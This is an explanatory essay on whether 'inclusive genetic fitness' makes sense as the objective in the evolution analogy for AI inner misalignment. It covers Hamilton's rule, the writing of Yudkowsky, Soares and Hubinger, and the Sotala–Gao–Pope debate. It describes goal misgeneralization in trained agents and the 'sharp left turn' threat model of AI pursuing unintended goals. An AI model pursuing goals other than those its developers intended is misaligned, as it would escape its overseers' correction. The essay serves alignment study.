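# Is inclusive genetic fitness a coherent target for human alignment?

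## What is inclusive fitness, and why is it called a goal that humans missed?

Inclusive fitness is a measure of reproductive success in evolutionary biology. It counts the offspring an organism produces by its own efforts, plus the extra offspring it causes its relatives to have, with close relatives counting for more than distant ones. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced it in a 1964 paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, to explain how animals could evolve to help each other even when helping left them with fewer offspring of their own.

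Some four decades later, the idea appeared in writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers want. Writers in this field said that evolution had optimised humans for "inclusive genetic fitness" (IGF), but that humans had ended up wanting other things. They meant this as a warning that training an AI on an objective might not produce an AI that wants that objective.

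### Selection, alleles and fitness

Organisms in a population differ partly because of their genes. Many genes come in different versions, called alleles. If carriers of one allele leave more offspring than carriers of other alleles of the same gene, that allele makes up a larger share of the next generation. Natural selection is this process repeated over many generations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates natural selection with the rattlesnake in *An Alien God* (2007). Alleles for a slightly better rattle probably spread because snakes with better rattles survived more often, so more copies of those alleles reached the next generation. The process didn't require anyone to decide that a rattle would be useful. Mutation is random, but an allele's effect on its carriers' reproduction is not, and even a small effect adds up over millions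 of years.

Fitness is roughly the expected number of offspring of a type of organism or of an allele. The exact definition is disputed, as it was in 1964, when Hamilton wrote in his companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, that there did not seem to be a comprehensive one.

A selection criterion is the property that determines which variants a selection process keeps, whether or not anyone wants that property. For a sieve, the criterion is grain size. A goal is an outcome that an agent represents and steers towards, so a sieve doesn't have one.

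### Hamilton's measure

The mathematical models of selection before Hamilton could explain almost no traits that harm the organisms that have them. Parental care was the main exception. A bird that gives an alarm call, for example, probably makes itself a little more noticeable to the approaching predator, so under those models alleles for calling should lose out to alleles for keeping quiet.

Hamilton began with parental care. An allele that makes parents look after their young can spread because each child has a one-half chance of carrying it. The same reasoning applies to other relatives. A full sibling also has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of any given allele, a half-sibling has a one-quarter chance, and a first cousin has a one-eighth chance. These fractions are values of the coefficient of relatedness, r, which measures the share of genes that two relatives have both inherited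 from a common ancestor, not the overall similarity of their DNA.

Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in two steps. Take the adult offspring that an individual actually produces, and strip out everything due to its social environment, so that what remains is what it would have produced without help or harm from others. Then add the effects that the individual itself has on the reproduction of its neighbours, multiplying each effect by r:

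inclusive fitness = own offspring − own offspring due to others' help + the sum of (r × extra offspring caused) over all relatives

Suppose a woman raises four children, one of whom survives only because her sister helped. The woman also helps her brother raise two children he would not otherwise have had. Her inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + (½ × 2) = 4. Harm works the same way with the signs reversed.

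The subtraction is easy to forget, but without it the fourth child would be counted twice, once in full for the mother and again, at one half, for the sister whose help made the birth possible. Hamilton's method credits each effect to the individual who caused it, so the woman gets no credit for nephews and nieces who would have been born anyway. Having a fertile brother does not by itself raise her inclusive fitness.

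From this follows a test for when selection favours helping, now known as Hamilton's rule:

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring. (Hamilton wrote the rule as b/c > 1/r, and multiplying both sides by r and c gives the modern form.) If a woman can help a sibling raise three extra children by having one fewer of her own, then r = ½, b = 3 and c = 1. Since rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, selection favours the help. With two extra children she would only break even. For a first cousin, r is ⅛, so three extra children would give an rb of only 0.375, and the benefit would have to exceed eight.

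We can check the sibling case by counting copies of an allele that prompts the help. The child the helper gives up would have had a one-half chance of carrying the allele, so the expected loss is 0.5 copies. Each of the three extra nephews and nieces has a one-quarter chance of carrying it, so the expected gain is 0.75 copies. The ratio of gain to loss is again 1.5 to 1.

Hamilton also proved that, within his model, average inclusive fitness always rises so long as individuals only confer benefits on one another. He could show less for cases where they do harm. In a species that follows the model, he wrote, each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" matters because the behaviour of his model organisms depends strictly on their genes, and none of them calculates anything. His mathematics dealt with averages over everyone of a given genetic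 type, although he thought the inclusive fitness of a single individual was a useful idea too.

### How the idea entered alignment writing

Yudkowsky brought the concept over from biology in a series of blog essays in November 2007. He credits the central idea of one of them, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. The essay uses taste buds as its example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them did better. The food supply has changed since then, but taste buds have not. Yudkowsky argued that a person deliberately trying to maximise inclusive genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless starving, yet people eat cookies all the time. They inherited a liking for sugar and fat that used to go along with fitness. Alignment writers call such a liking a proxy, and they call the conditions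 under which selection shaped a trait its ancestral environment.

Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why selection had not produced creatures that care only about inclusive genetic fitness. Such creatures would eat because they had worked out that food leads to reproduction, and would have no use for condoms. His answer is mostly about the order of events. For millions of years before any animal could plan far ahead, brains learned from rewards, and the rewards that evolved were for things close at hand, such as fatty food, which tended to lead to offspring much later. When brains capable of general planning appeared, they planned how to get the rewards already in place. This was a small modification, whereas rebuilding the whole system around an explicit concept of fitness would have meant redesigning many parts at once, which selection cannot do. So a single criterion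 "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". Yudkowsky was glad of this, and the essay is largely a defence of human values in their variety and hardly about machines.

A third essay, *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007), gives an example closer to engineering. For years, poultry breeders bred from the individual hens that laid the most eggs. Some of those hens laid more because they pecked their neighbours out of the way, so the breeders were also selecting for aggression, which they did not want. The hens' descendants needed clipped beaks or separate cages to keep them from killing each other. When researchers bred from the best groups of hens instead, average survival rose from 160 days to 348 in six generations, and egg mass per bird rose from 5.3 kg to 13.3 kg. Crude selection does often work, though. Yudkowsky mentions in the same essay that milk output per American cow doubled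 between 1905 and 1965 and then doubled again.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the connection to machine learning precise. Developers train a neural network by specifying an objective and running an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, that gradually adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score. The trained network may be a set of habits, or it may contain its own search process, which compares possible plans against an internal standard. Developers do not write that standard themselves, and it arises because it happened to give good scores during training.

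Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate what a system "is optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for". A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it optimises for nothing. Where a trained system does pursue something, and that something differs from its training objective, the system is a case of inner misalignment. Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, and it may head for the red objects with all its skill intact. (Outer misalignment is a different fault, a gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended.)

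They illustrate the distinction with evolution. Selection corresponds to the training algorithm, fitness to the objective, and human brains to the trained system with aims of its own. They use people's decisions not to have children as an example of the gap between fitness and human aims. In a footnote, they call the comparison an evocative analogy and, "to some extent", an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

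Yudkowsky relies on it much more in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone, hosted on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) site. In item 16, he claims that training an AI hard on an exact objective does not make it represent that objective internally and keep pursuing it in new conditions. His evidence is humans, who do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness and are "the only case we know about" in which an outer process of optimisation produced general intelligence. In item 15, he argues that humans diverged from fitness late and suddenly, with a burst of technology that included contraception, rather than as soon as they began farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. He expects the good behaviour of AI systems to fail just as suddenly after a jump in capability.

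Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made this the centre of a post of the same year, *A central AI alignment problem*. Apes under selection for IGF eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They could not do either for the sake of IGF, since they cannot follow the reasoning. Their human descendants can follow it, but it makes no difference to them, and "they invent condoms". Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with a calculation of its effect on their fitness. He calls the corresponding moment in AI the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to carry over to domains far beyond its training but its apparent good aims do not. He explains this difference by saying that many different tasks all teach the common structure of sound reasoning, whereas nothing comparable leads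 a capable mind towards any particular goal.

The argument is still in use. Yudkowsky and Soares based the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" in their 2025 book on it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the chapter as a cautionary tale from evolution. In an online supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, they respond to readers who point out that many humans want children. They say that people care about love and family, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but that hardly anyone cares about the genes themselves.

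### The evolution argument, step by step

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection built human brains, and throughout that history its criterion was inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The resulting humans do not have inclusive genetic fitness as a goal. They want proxies such as sex, sweetness and status.
3. In the ancestral environment, pursuing the proxies served fitness well enough. Once humans could remake their surroundings, the two came apart, with contraception as the standard example.
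4. So a process that selects hard on one criterion can produce a general intelligence that pursues something else.
5. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the relevant respect: it too keeps whatever scores well, whichever internal aim produced the score.
6. So training an AI on an objective need not produce an AI that seeks it, and the mismatch may stay hidden until the AI is highly capable and in unfamiliar conditions.

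The last step says "need not", which is roughly the conclusion Hubinger and colleagues draw from evolution. One real case is enough to support that conclusion, provided it is the right kind of case. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that we should expect the mismatch by default. One case cannot establish this by itself, so their version also depends heavily on the resemblance in step 5 and on Soares's claim about why abilities spread and goals do not.

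Both versions combine several questions. One is whether evolution, which has no mind or foresight, can have a goal at all, as the claim that it optimised humans *for* something suggests. Another is what that goal would be. Hamilton's measure is a weighted count of offspring, Hubinger and colleagues write of people caring about their alleles' frequency in the population, and *AGI Ruin* uses both "inclusive genetic fitness" and "inclusive reproductive fitness". These may or may not all be the same quantity.

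Saying that humans "missed" the goal also assumes that they could have hit it. Yudkowsky himself pointed out in 2007 that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, which raises the question of whether an ancestral human could have wanted it.

Whether humans fall short of fitness is a separate question from whether they care about it, because someone can leave many descendants without caring about fitness at all. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written debate between Jacob Cannell and the blogger TekhneMakre, both agree that most people are not trying hard to spread their genes. Cannell still considers humanity a great success by evolution's measure because there are so many people.

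The analogy with AI compares fitness to a training objective, but developers choose a training objective because they want something from the system, and no one chose fitness. Some critics therefore think the argument mistakes what selection favoured for what somebody intended. In Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the optimist suggests that one could equally say that evolution trained humans to mate, hunt and find allies, and got roughly that. If the critics are right, it is still unclear how much of the warning about AI depends on this mistake.

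## Can natural selection have a goal, and would fitness be it?

Natural selection cannot literally have a goal, because it has no representation of an outcome to steer towards. Hardly anyone in the debate about AI disagrees. Yet biologists often describe evolution in terms of purposes and find it useful to do so, which suggests that selection could have a goal in some looser sense. We would still have to ask whether that goal is fitness or only the many separate traits that selection has favoured at different times.

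### Proximate and ultimate causes

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr separated two kinds of answer to the question of why an animal does something. A proximate explanation describes the mechanisms inside the animal, such as its nerves, hormones and habits. An ultimate explanation describes why ancestors with those mechanisms left more offspring than others did.

Worker honeybees eat eggs that their fellow workers lay. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) considers the explanation that the workers want the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. This is fair shorthand for an ultimate explanation. A worker is usually more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so by Hamilton's rule alleles for eating other workers' eggs can spread. But it is false as a proximate explanation, because a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its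 behaviour too rigid, for it to want anything of the kind.

The observation that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness but humans want other things combines two kinds of explanation. The ultimate explanation is why brains like ours spread, and the proximate one is what those brains want. We have no general reason to expect animals to desire whatever ultimately explains their behaviour. Honeybees don't want inclusive fitness either, and nobody calls them misaligned. Alignment writers would mostly accept this, since it is close to their own point. But it means the gap between fitness and desire is normal for evolved animals, not something that went wrong with humans.

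Mayr thought that much of what organisms do is directed at an end. He called a process "teleonomic" if it has an end point and follows an evolved program, as a salmon's return to its home stream does. He used "purposive" only for behaviour in which an animal represents an outcome and tries to attain it, which he thought was common among mammals and birds. Both words apply to organisms and their activities but not to the evolutionary process, which has no program to follow and no end point.

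The end point of a behaviour can also differ from the advantage that explains it, even in very simple animals. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that this movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, which one can check with artificial lamps, but that the benefit is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton respond to light, which is only correlated with whatever helps them reproduce. The human taste for sugar is related to fitness in much the same way.

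### Mother Nature's reasons

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of talking about evolution as though it had a mind. He distinguished three "stances" from which we can predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out causes and effects. From the design stance, we assume a thing has a function and performs it well, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict its behaviour from its beliefs and desires. Dennett recommended the intentional stance for people, animals and natural selection, which he called "Mother Nature".

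Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, describes Dennett's example of a bird that nests on the ground. When a predator approaches, the bird pretends to have a broken wing and so draws it away from the chicks. This makes sense because the predator will find the chicks unless something distracts it, it would chase an adult bird if it thought the bird was easy to catch, and a bird that seems unable to fly looks easy to catch. The bird has never gone through this argument, but the argument still explains why the behaviour evolved. Dennett called it a free-floating rationale. He said that Mother Nature, not the bird, recognised it, and immediately added, "That is to say: nobody."

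Dennett claimed that we miss real patterns in evolution unless we look at it as if it had a hidden designer, though he did not believe it had one. Von Bülow argues that we don't need to go that far, because Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation. Beliefs help explain human behaviour partly because they can be false. For example, a driver may fail to stop because he mistook the clutch for the brake. Mother Nature could perhaps be similarly mistaken in "believing" that good eyesight helps a certain animal to reproduce, if the group were small and lightning happened to strike the animals with the poorest sight. Over many generations and large numbers, luck of this kind averages out. The "beliefs" then always match the facts, so we can cite the facts instead.

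Von Bülow's account leaves a filter that persistently favours some quality and whatever promotes that quality in the circumstances. In evolution, the quality is the ability to reproduce better than others in the population. Selection favours good eyesight where it helps with reproduction, but animals in dark caves, where it doesn't help, may lose their eyes. Treating this as a goal only makes sense for one population at a time. Across all of life, selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping, and it is hard to think of a sensible aim that would include both.

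Relying on Dennett here raises a further problem. Ruth Millikan points out in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that he takes the intentional stance to be more basic than the design stance, which leaves some freedom in how we interpret nature's purposes. Millikan does not share his view, but if he is right, there may be no fact about whether Mother Nature "wanted" fitness or only good eyesight. It would then be odd to complain that humans failed to want the same thing.

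### Okasha's condition

Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating the evolutionary process as one. Describing a cactus's spines as its strategy against herbivores treats the cactus as an agent, while saying that evolution gave the cactus spines because evolution wanted cacti to survive treats the process as an agent. According to Robert A. Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks that talk of organisms as agents is often well grounded, but that talk of the process as an agent is often confused. Jonathan Birch, in another review, gives Okasha's reasons for rejecting the latter: natural selection is not an agent, it is not directed at a goal, and it does not reliably maximise any quantity except under restrictive assumptions.

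Okasha sets a condition for describing even organisms as agents, which he calls unity of purpose. The organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall end, its fitness (or perhaps its inclusive fitness). When this condition is met, describing the organism as an agent captures the fact that its parts work together, which a list of their functions would leave out.

Okasha gives cases in which the condition partly fails. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant X chromosome whose genes disrupt sperm production, leaving them with no Y-bearing sperm and far fewer working sperm than normal males. This is bad for the fly but good for the X chromosome, since all the working sperm carry it. Most of the fly's other traits, such as its mating behaviour, do serve its reproduction. An ant infected by a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass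 every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs this to happen to complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did was for its own benefit would misunderstand this behaviour.

Such cases are exceptions, because organisms have evolved ways of limiting conflict among their genes and cells. It is less clear how strict the condition should be. Wilson objects that if a single trait with a different history were enough to destroy unity, hardly any organism would have it. People also remain agents despite much inner conflict, so he prefers to treat unity as a matter of degree. (In the 2022 paper, Okasha requires only that internal conflict be largely absent.) Birch points out that the parts of a watch all serve one purpose, yet nobody finds it useful to think of the watch as an agent. He suspects that agency also requires flexible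 behaviour, because an organism that can behave in several ways faces something like a choice.

Humans qualify under any of these accounts, so Okasha's view allows us to say that human traits, taken together, look much like instruments for leaving descendants. This claim is about why the traits evolved. It doesn't follow that a person has fitness as a goal, or that evolution tried to produce people with that goal.

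Biologists disagree about whether the language of agents and goals is worth the risk. Gardner (2019), replying to Okasha, defends it as a working tool, arguing that people solve some logical puzzles much more easily when the puzzles are about agents with goals, and that biologists who think this way are more likely to notice interesting effects. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, discusses the opposing view of Peter Godfrey-Smith, who called it a trap because people who start thinking about little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith's book gave no examples of anyone falling into the trap. Both sides could be right, since this way of thinking may help a biologist work out why bees eat eggs and still mislead someone asking what humans were meant to want.

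### Selection of objects and selection for properties

Even if evolution has no goal, it may still have a selection criterion, and that criterion might be fitness. The philosopher Elliott Sober offered a useful way to think about this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a toy that belonged to his young son. The toy is a closed cylinder with a stack of platforms inside. As *From Toys to Games* describes it, the platforms have holes that get narrower towards the base, and the balls inside come in different sizes and colours. When a child shakes the toy, the smallest balls end up at the bottom.

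Suppose all the smallest balls are green and none of the others are. The toy then brings the green balls to the bottom, so there has been selection *of* green balls. But there has been selection *for* small size only, because the balls got through the holes by being small. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large green one would have got stuck.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection for a trait in a population if having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if the organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason. He was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who doubted that there could be facts about selection for a trait without either a mind that chooses or general laws about which traits are fitter. The toy sorts by size and not by colour, even though it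 has no mind.

Under Sober's definition, "there is selection for fitness" would mean that being likely to leave more offspring causes organisms to leave more offspring, which is close to empty. Darker wings or resistance to a poison can cause an organism to survive, but fitness looks more like a summary of such causes than another one of them. Sober compared it to life expectancy. A smoker has a shorter life expectancy than a non-smoker, but the smoker dies from smoking, not from having a low life expectancy.

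Philosophers have not settled which of the two notions should define natural selection. Tim Lewens, in *The natures of selection* (2010), argues that Sober himself sometimes identifies the force of selection with variation in fitness and sometimes with selection for properties, and that the comparison with life expectancy shows how the two can differ. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, observes that definitions based on differences in fitness have coexisted for decades with definitions based on a causal relation that involves a trait. Alignment writers later had much the same disagreement, apparently without realizing it.

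### Fitness as a measure of strength

In 2023, Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, argued that "evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness" is a loose shorthand that misleads people. In Sotala's view, evolution selects for particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it is selecting for them. Sotala skimmed two textbooks on evolution. Neither seemed to describe it as a process that optimises for fitness, and both warned against treating it as an agent.

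Sotala's main example is a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. Suppose one gene controls colour, with a "light" allele, B1, and a "dark" allele, B2, and each moth has two copies of the gene. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which B1 has a frequency of 0.6. The breeder finds all the B1B1 moths light enough to breed, along with three-quarters of the mixed (B1B2) moths and half of the B2B2 moths, perhaps because other things affect colour too. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

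| Genotype | Moths | Moths that breed | B1 copies passed on | B2 copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1B2 | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2B2 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

B1 went from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400/120 = 45. B2 went from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. B1 now makes up 5,400 of 8,000 copies, a frequency of 0.675.

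The role of fitness in this calculation is easier to see in a general form:

new frequency = old frequency × (fitness of the allele ÷ average fitness)

Average fitness here is 8,000/200 = 40, and 0.6 × 45/40 = 0.675. So fitness is a multiplier that determines how fast an allele spreads, and it contains no information about colour. If the breeder had preferred dark moths just as strongly, with all the B2B2 moths breeding and only half of the B1B1 moths, the same arithmetic would have given B1 a fitness of 30 and B2 42.5.

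Average fitness also rises as B1 spreads. If the moths mate at random and the breeder's standards stay the same, about 84 in 100 of the next generation will be light enough to breed, up from 80. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and lightness raised fitness as a result. Nobody would say that the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness and that this favoured lightness. By definition, whatever a breeder selects for has the highest fitness. Sotala then replaces the breeder with hungry birds. The equations stay the same, so Sotala concludes that saying natural selection optimised the moths for a colour that fits their surroundings is more informative than saying it optimised them for fitness.

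The other half of the argument is that the traits selection favours change over time and sometimes reverse. In England, most peppered moths used to be light, which hid them from birds. When factories blackened some of the cities, dark moths became common there, and when the pollution cleared, light ones took over again. In bacteria, selection can run in a cycle. Some bacteria evolve a toxin together with an antidote, which helps them while they are rare because the toxin kills their competitors. Once they have taken over, every survivor is immune, so making the toxin wastes energy and selection favours bacteria that stop. When none of them make the toxin, the antidote is wasteful too, and once the antidote is gone, making the toxin is useful again. Sotala adds that selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A process that favours a trait at one time and its opposite at another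 doesn't seem to have a single goal, and Sotala thinks we shouldn't expect it to have produced minds that do.

The moth calculation shows that a number called fitness can be high without anything having aimed at it. The reversals are weaker evidence because, as Sober points out, any general statement about selection for a trait has to specify the environment, which includes predators, diseases and the other traits in the population. Selection can without contradiction favour a toxin where the neighbours lack the antidote and disfavour it where they have it. One commenter on Sotala's argument took this further, arguing that animals that move between cold and warm places have always been under selection for the single trait "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur". Some animals do have coats that work like that. In principle, one could write out fitness itself as an enormous list of such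 conditions, and selection would always favour it. No animal has the whole list, because brains and unused genes take resources to maintain.

### Gao's reply about causes

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, accepted most of Sotala's facts and agreed that "IGF is the objective" is sloppy, but denied that evolution picks traits at random. Light or dark moths become more common depending on which colour helps them survive and reproduce. If moths drifted between light and dark for reasons unrelated to survival, it would be wrong to call survival and reproduction what the process optimises. Since colour follows survival so closely, Gao found it reasonable to say that survival and reproduction are nearer to being the objective than any particular colour is.

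Gao also rejected the inference from the breeder to the birds. The equations are the same, but causation runs in opposite directions. A breeder can pick a colour at random and then arrange the moths' surroundings so that moths of that colour have the most offspring. In nature, the surroundings are set by chance, and which colour does well depends on them.

If lightness turned out to make moths sickly, the breeder would keep the light moths warm, feed them well and carry on, because light moths are the goal. In a wood, nobody does this, and the light allele becomes rarer if sickness reduces the number of offspring by more than camouflage increases it. The breeder keeps the same target colour and adjusts everything else to it, but in the wood colour can change too, and the only constant is that alleles whose carriers leave more offspring spread.

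This seems to me a good reply to the claim that fitness is only a measure, although it does not address the moth arithmetic. Von Bülow had described the same structure in 2014, in which the filter favours reproductive ability, and favours eyesight as a means to it. Sober's definition of selection-for also has this structure, since the traits vary from case to case but must always cause survival and reproduction.

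Sober also makes a concession that helps Sotala. He says that selection for equal numbers of sons and daughters has little in common with selection for altruism, beyond both being selection. Each has its own laws about when it arises, as gravity and electrical attraction do in physics. What happens next follows a shared set of laws, just as forces from any source obey F = ma. On this picture, fitness has a role like that of force. It is real, and it puts quite different causes on one scale, but it is no more the goal of selection than force is the goal of a falling stone.

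So it is reasonable to call reproductive success the criterion of natural selection, if this means the common effect by which traits spread and not something evolution was trying to bring about. Gao claimed only this much. He had little interest in defending the word "objective" and thought the warning about AI would still hold without it.

### Whether AlphaGo has the same problem

The two also disagreed about how much a changing criterion distinguishes evolution from AI training. Sotala had contrasted evolution with training an AI to classify pictures, where the developers reward the same thing throughout. Gao replied that evolution is more like reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and its developers' software rewards it for good results, especially when several systems compete. His example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A tactic may work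 well against weak opponents early in training, but it stops earning rewards once all the opponents have learned to defend against it.

Sotala answered that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, and only its tactics change. The bacteria seemed different, because selection first favours making the toxin and then favours not making it. Sotala compared this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, then for winning again.

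That comparison treats making a toxin as a goal, when it is a tactic. Dropping the toxin when it no longer kills rivals is like dropping an opening that every opponent can now answer. To match a reward for losing, selection would have to favour bacteria that left fewer descendants than their rivals. Gao similarly said that winning always means having more territory, though a winning board can look very different depending on the opponent, and that reproducing successfully always means having a lot of children, though it can look very different depending on the dangers.

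Sotala anticipated this answer and made a better point. AlphaGo's rewards consistently shape its "mind" towards one kind of outcome, whereas evolution gave humans a mixture of motives that compete for a person's attention. Some, such as wanting surviving children, bear directly on reproduction, while others, such as wanting to make great art, do so only very indirectly. AlphaGo could pursue victory directly from the beginning, but our ancestors evolved most of their motives before they could reason about reproduction.

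Gao doubted that AlphaGo is as single-minded as this suggests. He predicted that we would find little reasoning from an abstract goal of winning inside AlphaGo, and many separate drives, each suited to some kind of situation on the board. Sotala expected the same, but thought the rewards would still have shaped all those drives towards victory. Neither had evidence from inside the program. AlphaGo is also an awkward example for both, because its designers built in a search that looks ahead and favours moves with a good estimated chance of winning. Some of its focus on winning therefore comes from that design and not from rewards.

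Gao is right that, in both Go and evolution, the criterion can stay the same while the tactics that satisfy it change. But that doesn't show that a constant criterion produces a system that pursues it. If Gao's guess about AlphaGo is correct, it doesn't necessarily do so even in Go, where the criterion is very simple.

### Reward as the size of a step

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, agreed with Sotala and made a parallel claim about AI training. People speak of reward as the thing that a reinforcement learning system is trained to seek. Pope argued that it is better to think of reward as setting the strength of each update. He pointed to REINFORCE, a standard textbook algorithm, whose rule for adjusting a network is, in simplified form:

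change in parameters = α × G × ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and the last term (a gradient) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The learning rate, α, is a fixed number that keeps the steps small. G is the sum of the rewards that followed the action. If G is twice as large, the step is twice as long, but the action still determines its direction. Reward therefore multiplies the learning rate, much as fitness multiplies an allele's frequency in the moth example. Pope noted, though, that current algorithms can be more complicated.

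He concluded that we should judge how predictable a training process is by looking at which behaviours it reinforced and expecting more of those, rather than by comparing its "true" outer objective with the system's "true" inner one.

This correctly describes a single step. But averaged over the actions that the network might take, the REINFORCE updates point in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, which is why the algorithm works. So reward multiplies each update and is also the quantity that the updates tend to increase over many steps. Fitness has the same two roles in the breeder's moths. It multiplies the frequency of each allele, and average fitness rises as a result, at least while the breeder's taste stays constant.

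Pope also cited *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which reported that systems that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour often do well even with the wrong rewards, such as zero for everything or the true rewards with their signs reversed. This is hard to explain if reward is all that matters. But the paper also notes that systems that learn by acting for themselves are known to be sensitive to how their developers design the reward. Natural selection works on organisms that act for themselves, so this result supports the comparison with evolution less than it supports Pope's general point.

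A commenter raised a more basic difficulty by asking what this view could ever get wrong. If people have two eyes, the claim that evolution selected for people with two eyes seems bound to be true. One of Pope's own examples shows why this matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the upper right. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. Pope counted this as a high degree of consistency, since the mouse kept doing exactly what training had reinforced. But every successful training run had reached both the corner and the cheese, so no one could have told from those runs which of the two the mouse had learned to seek.

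## Is there one quantity that natural selection maximises?

Alleles spread when their carriers leave more offspring, so we can call reproductive success the criterion of natural selection. A person who wanted to maximise it would still have to decide what to count. They could aim for the most descendants or the largest share of the next generation, and they could look one generation ahead or fifty. They could even favour one of their own alleles at the expense of the rest. Biologists use all of these measures for different problems, and the measures sometimes imply opposite choices. Biologists have also argued for most of a century about whether selection maximises any of them.

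### Share or number

Smith, Doulcier and colleagues distinguish absolute fitness from relative fitness in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. Absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring that an organism of a given type can expect over a complete life cycle. Relative fitness compares that number with the numbers for other types in the population. Both give the same ranking within one generation, but the distinction matters when an allele changes how well the whole population survives and reproduces.

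TekhneMakre described such a case in the comments on Jacob Cannell's post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Cannell had proposed that evolution's measure of success is something like the number of copies of a gene. TekhneMakre asked readers to imagine two alleles, A and B. Organisms with A reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of A makes the whole species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. B has the opposite effects, so its carriers reproduce slightly less than others, but each copy slightly raises reproduction across the whole species.

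For example, suppose an asexual species would number a million without A. One organism in ten carries A, and carriers leave 5% more offspring than the others. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. After 100 generations it has grown by a factor of about 131, from 1:9 to nearly 15:1, so A has risen from 10% to about 94%. Suppose also that A shrinks the species in proportion to the share of organisms that carry it, reaching a fifth when they all do. By generation 100, only about 813,000 organisms are left, and A is still spreading.

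If B also starts at 10% and its carriers leave 5% fewer offspring than the others, it falls below 0.1% in the same time. This happens even if the species would have grown to 1.2 million had every organism carried B.

The harm that A does to everyone does not affect how fast it spreads, because that depends only on the ratio of A's fitness to the average fitness, as with the breeder's moths. Anything that cuts everybody's fitness by a fifth lowers both A's fitness and the average by a fifth, so the ratio stays the same.

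Copies of A do become more numerous in this example, but a more extreme allele could lose copies while its relative frequency rose. One commenter objected that if an allele reduced a species from a million members to ten, and all ten survivors carried it, its relative frequency would be 100%. That is a strange notion of success, but another commenter pointed out that avoiding extinction is not a goal of evolution.

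As an exception, TekhneMakre allowed that selection comes closer to favouring sheer numbers while a species still has room to grow. This doesn't last, because the species soon fills the available space. In an asexual population of constant size, each parent leaves one surviving offspring on average, however well adapted the organisms are.

### One year or many

A hypothetical annual plant comes in two types. The steady type leaves 2 offspring every year. The risky type leaves 4 in a wet year and an average of 0.5 in a dry one, and wet and dry years are equally likely. The risky type averages 2.25, so it seems fitter if we look one year ahead.

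Growth multiplies from year to year, however. After one wet year and one dry year, the risky type has multiplied by 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the steady type by 2 × 2 = 4. The right average for this purpose is the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would give the same result:

geometric mean of the risky type = √(4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.41

Over ten years, five of them wet, one steady plant would have 1,024 descendants and one risky plant would have 32.

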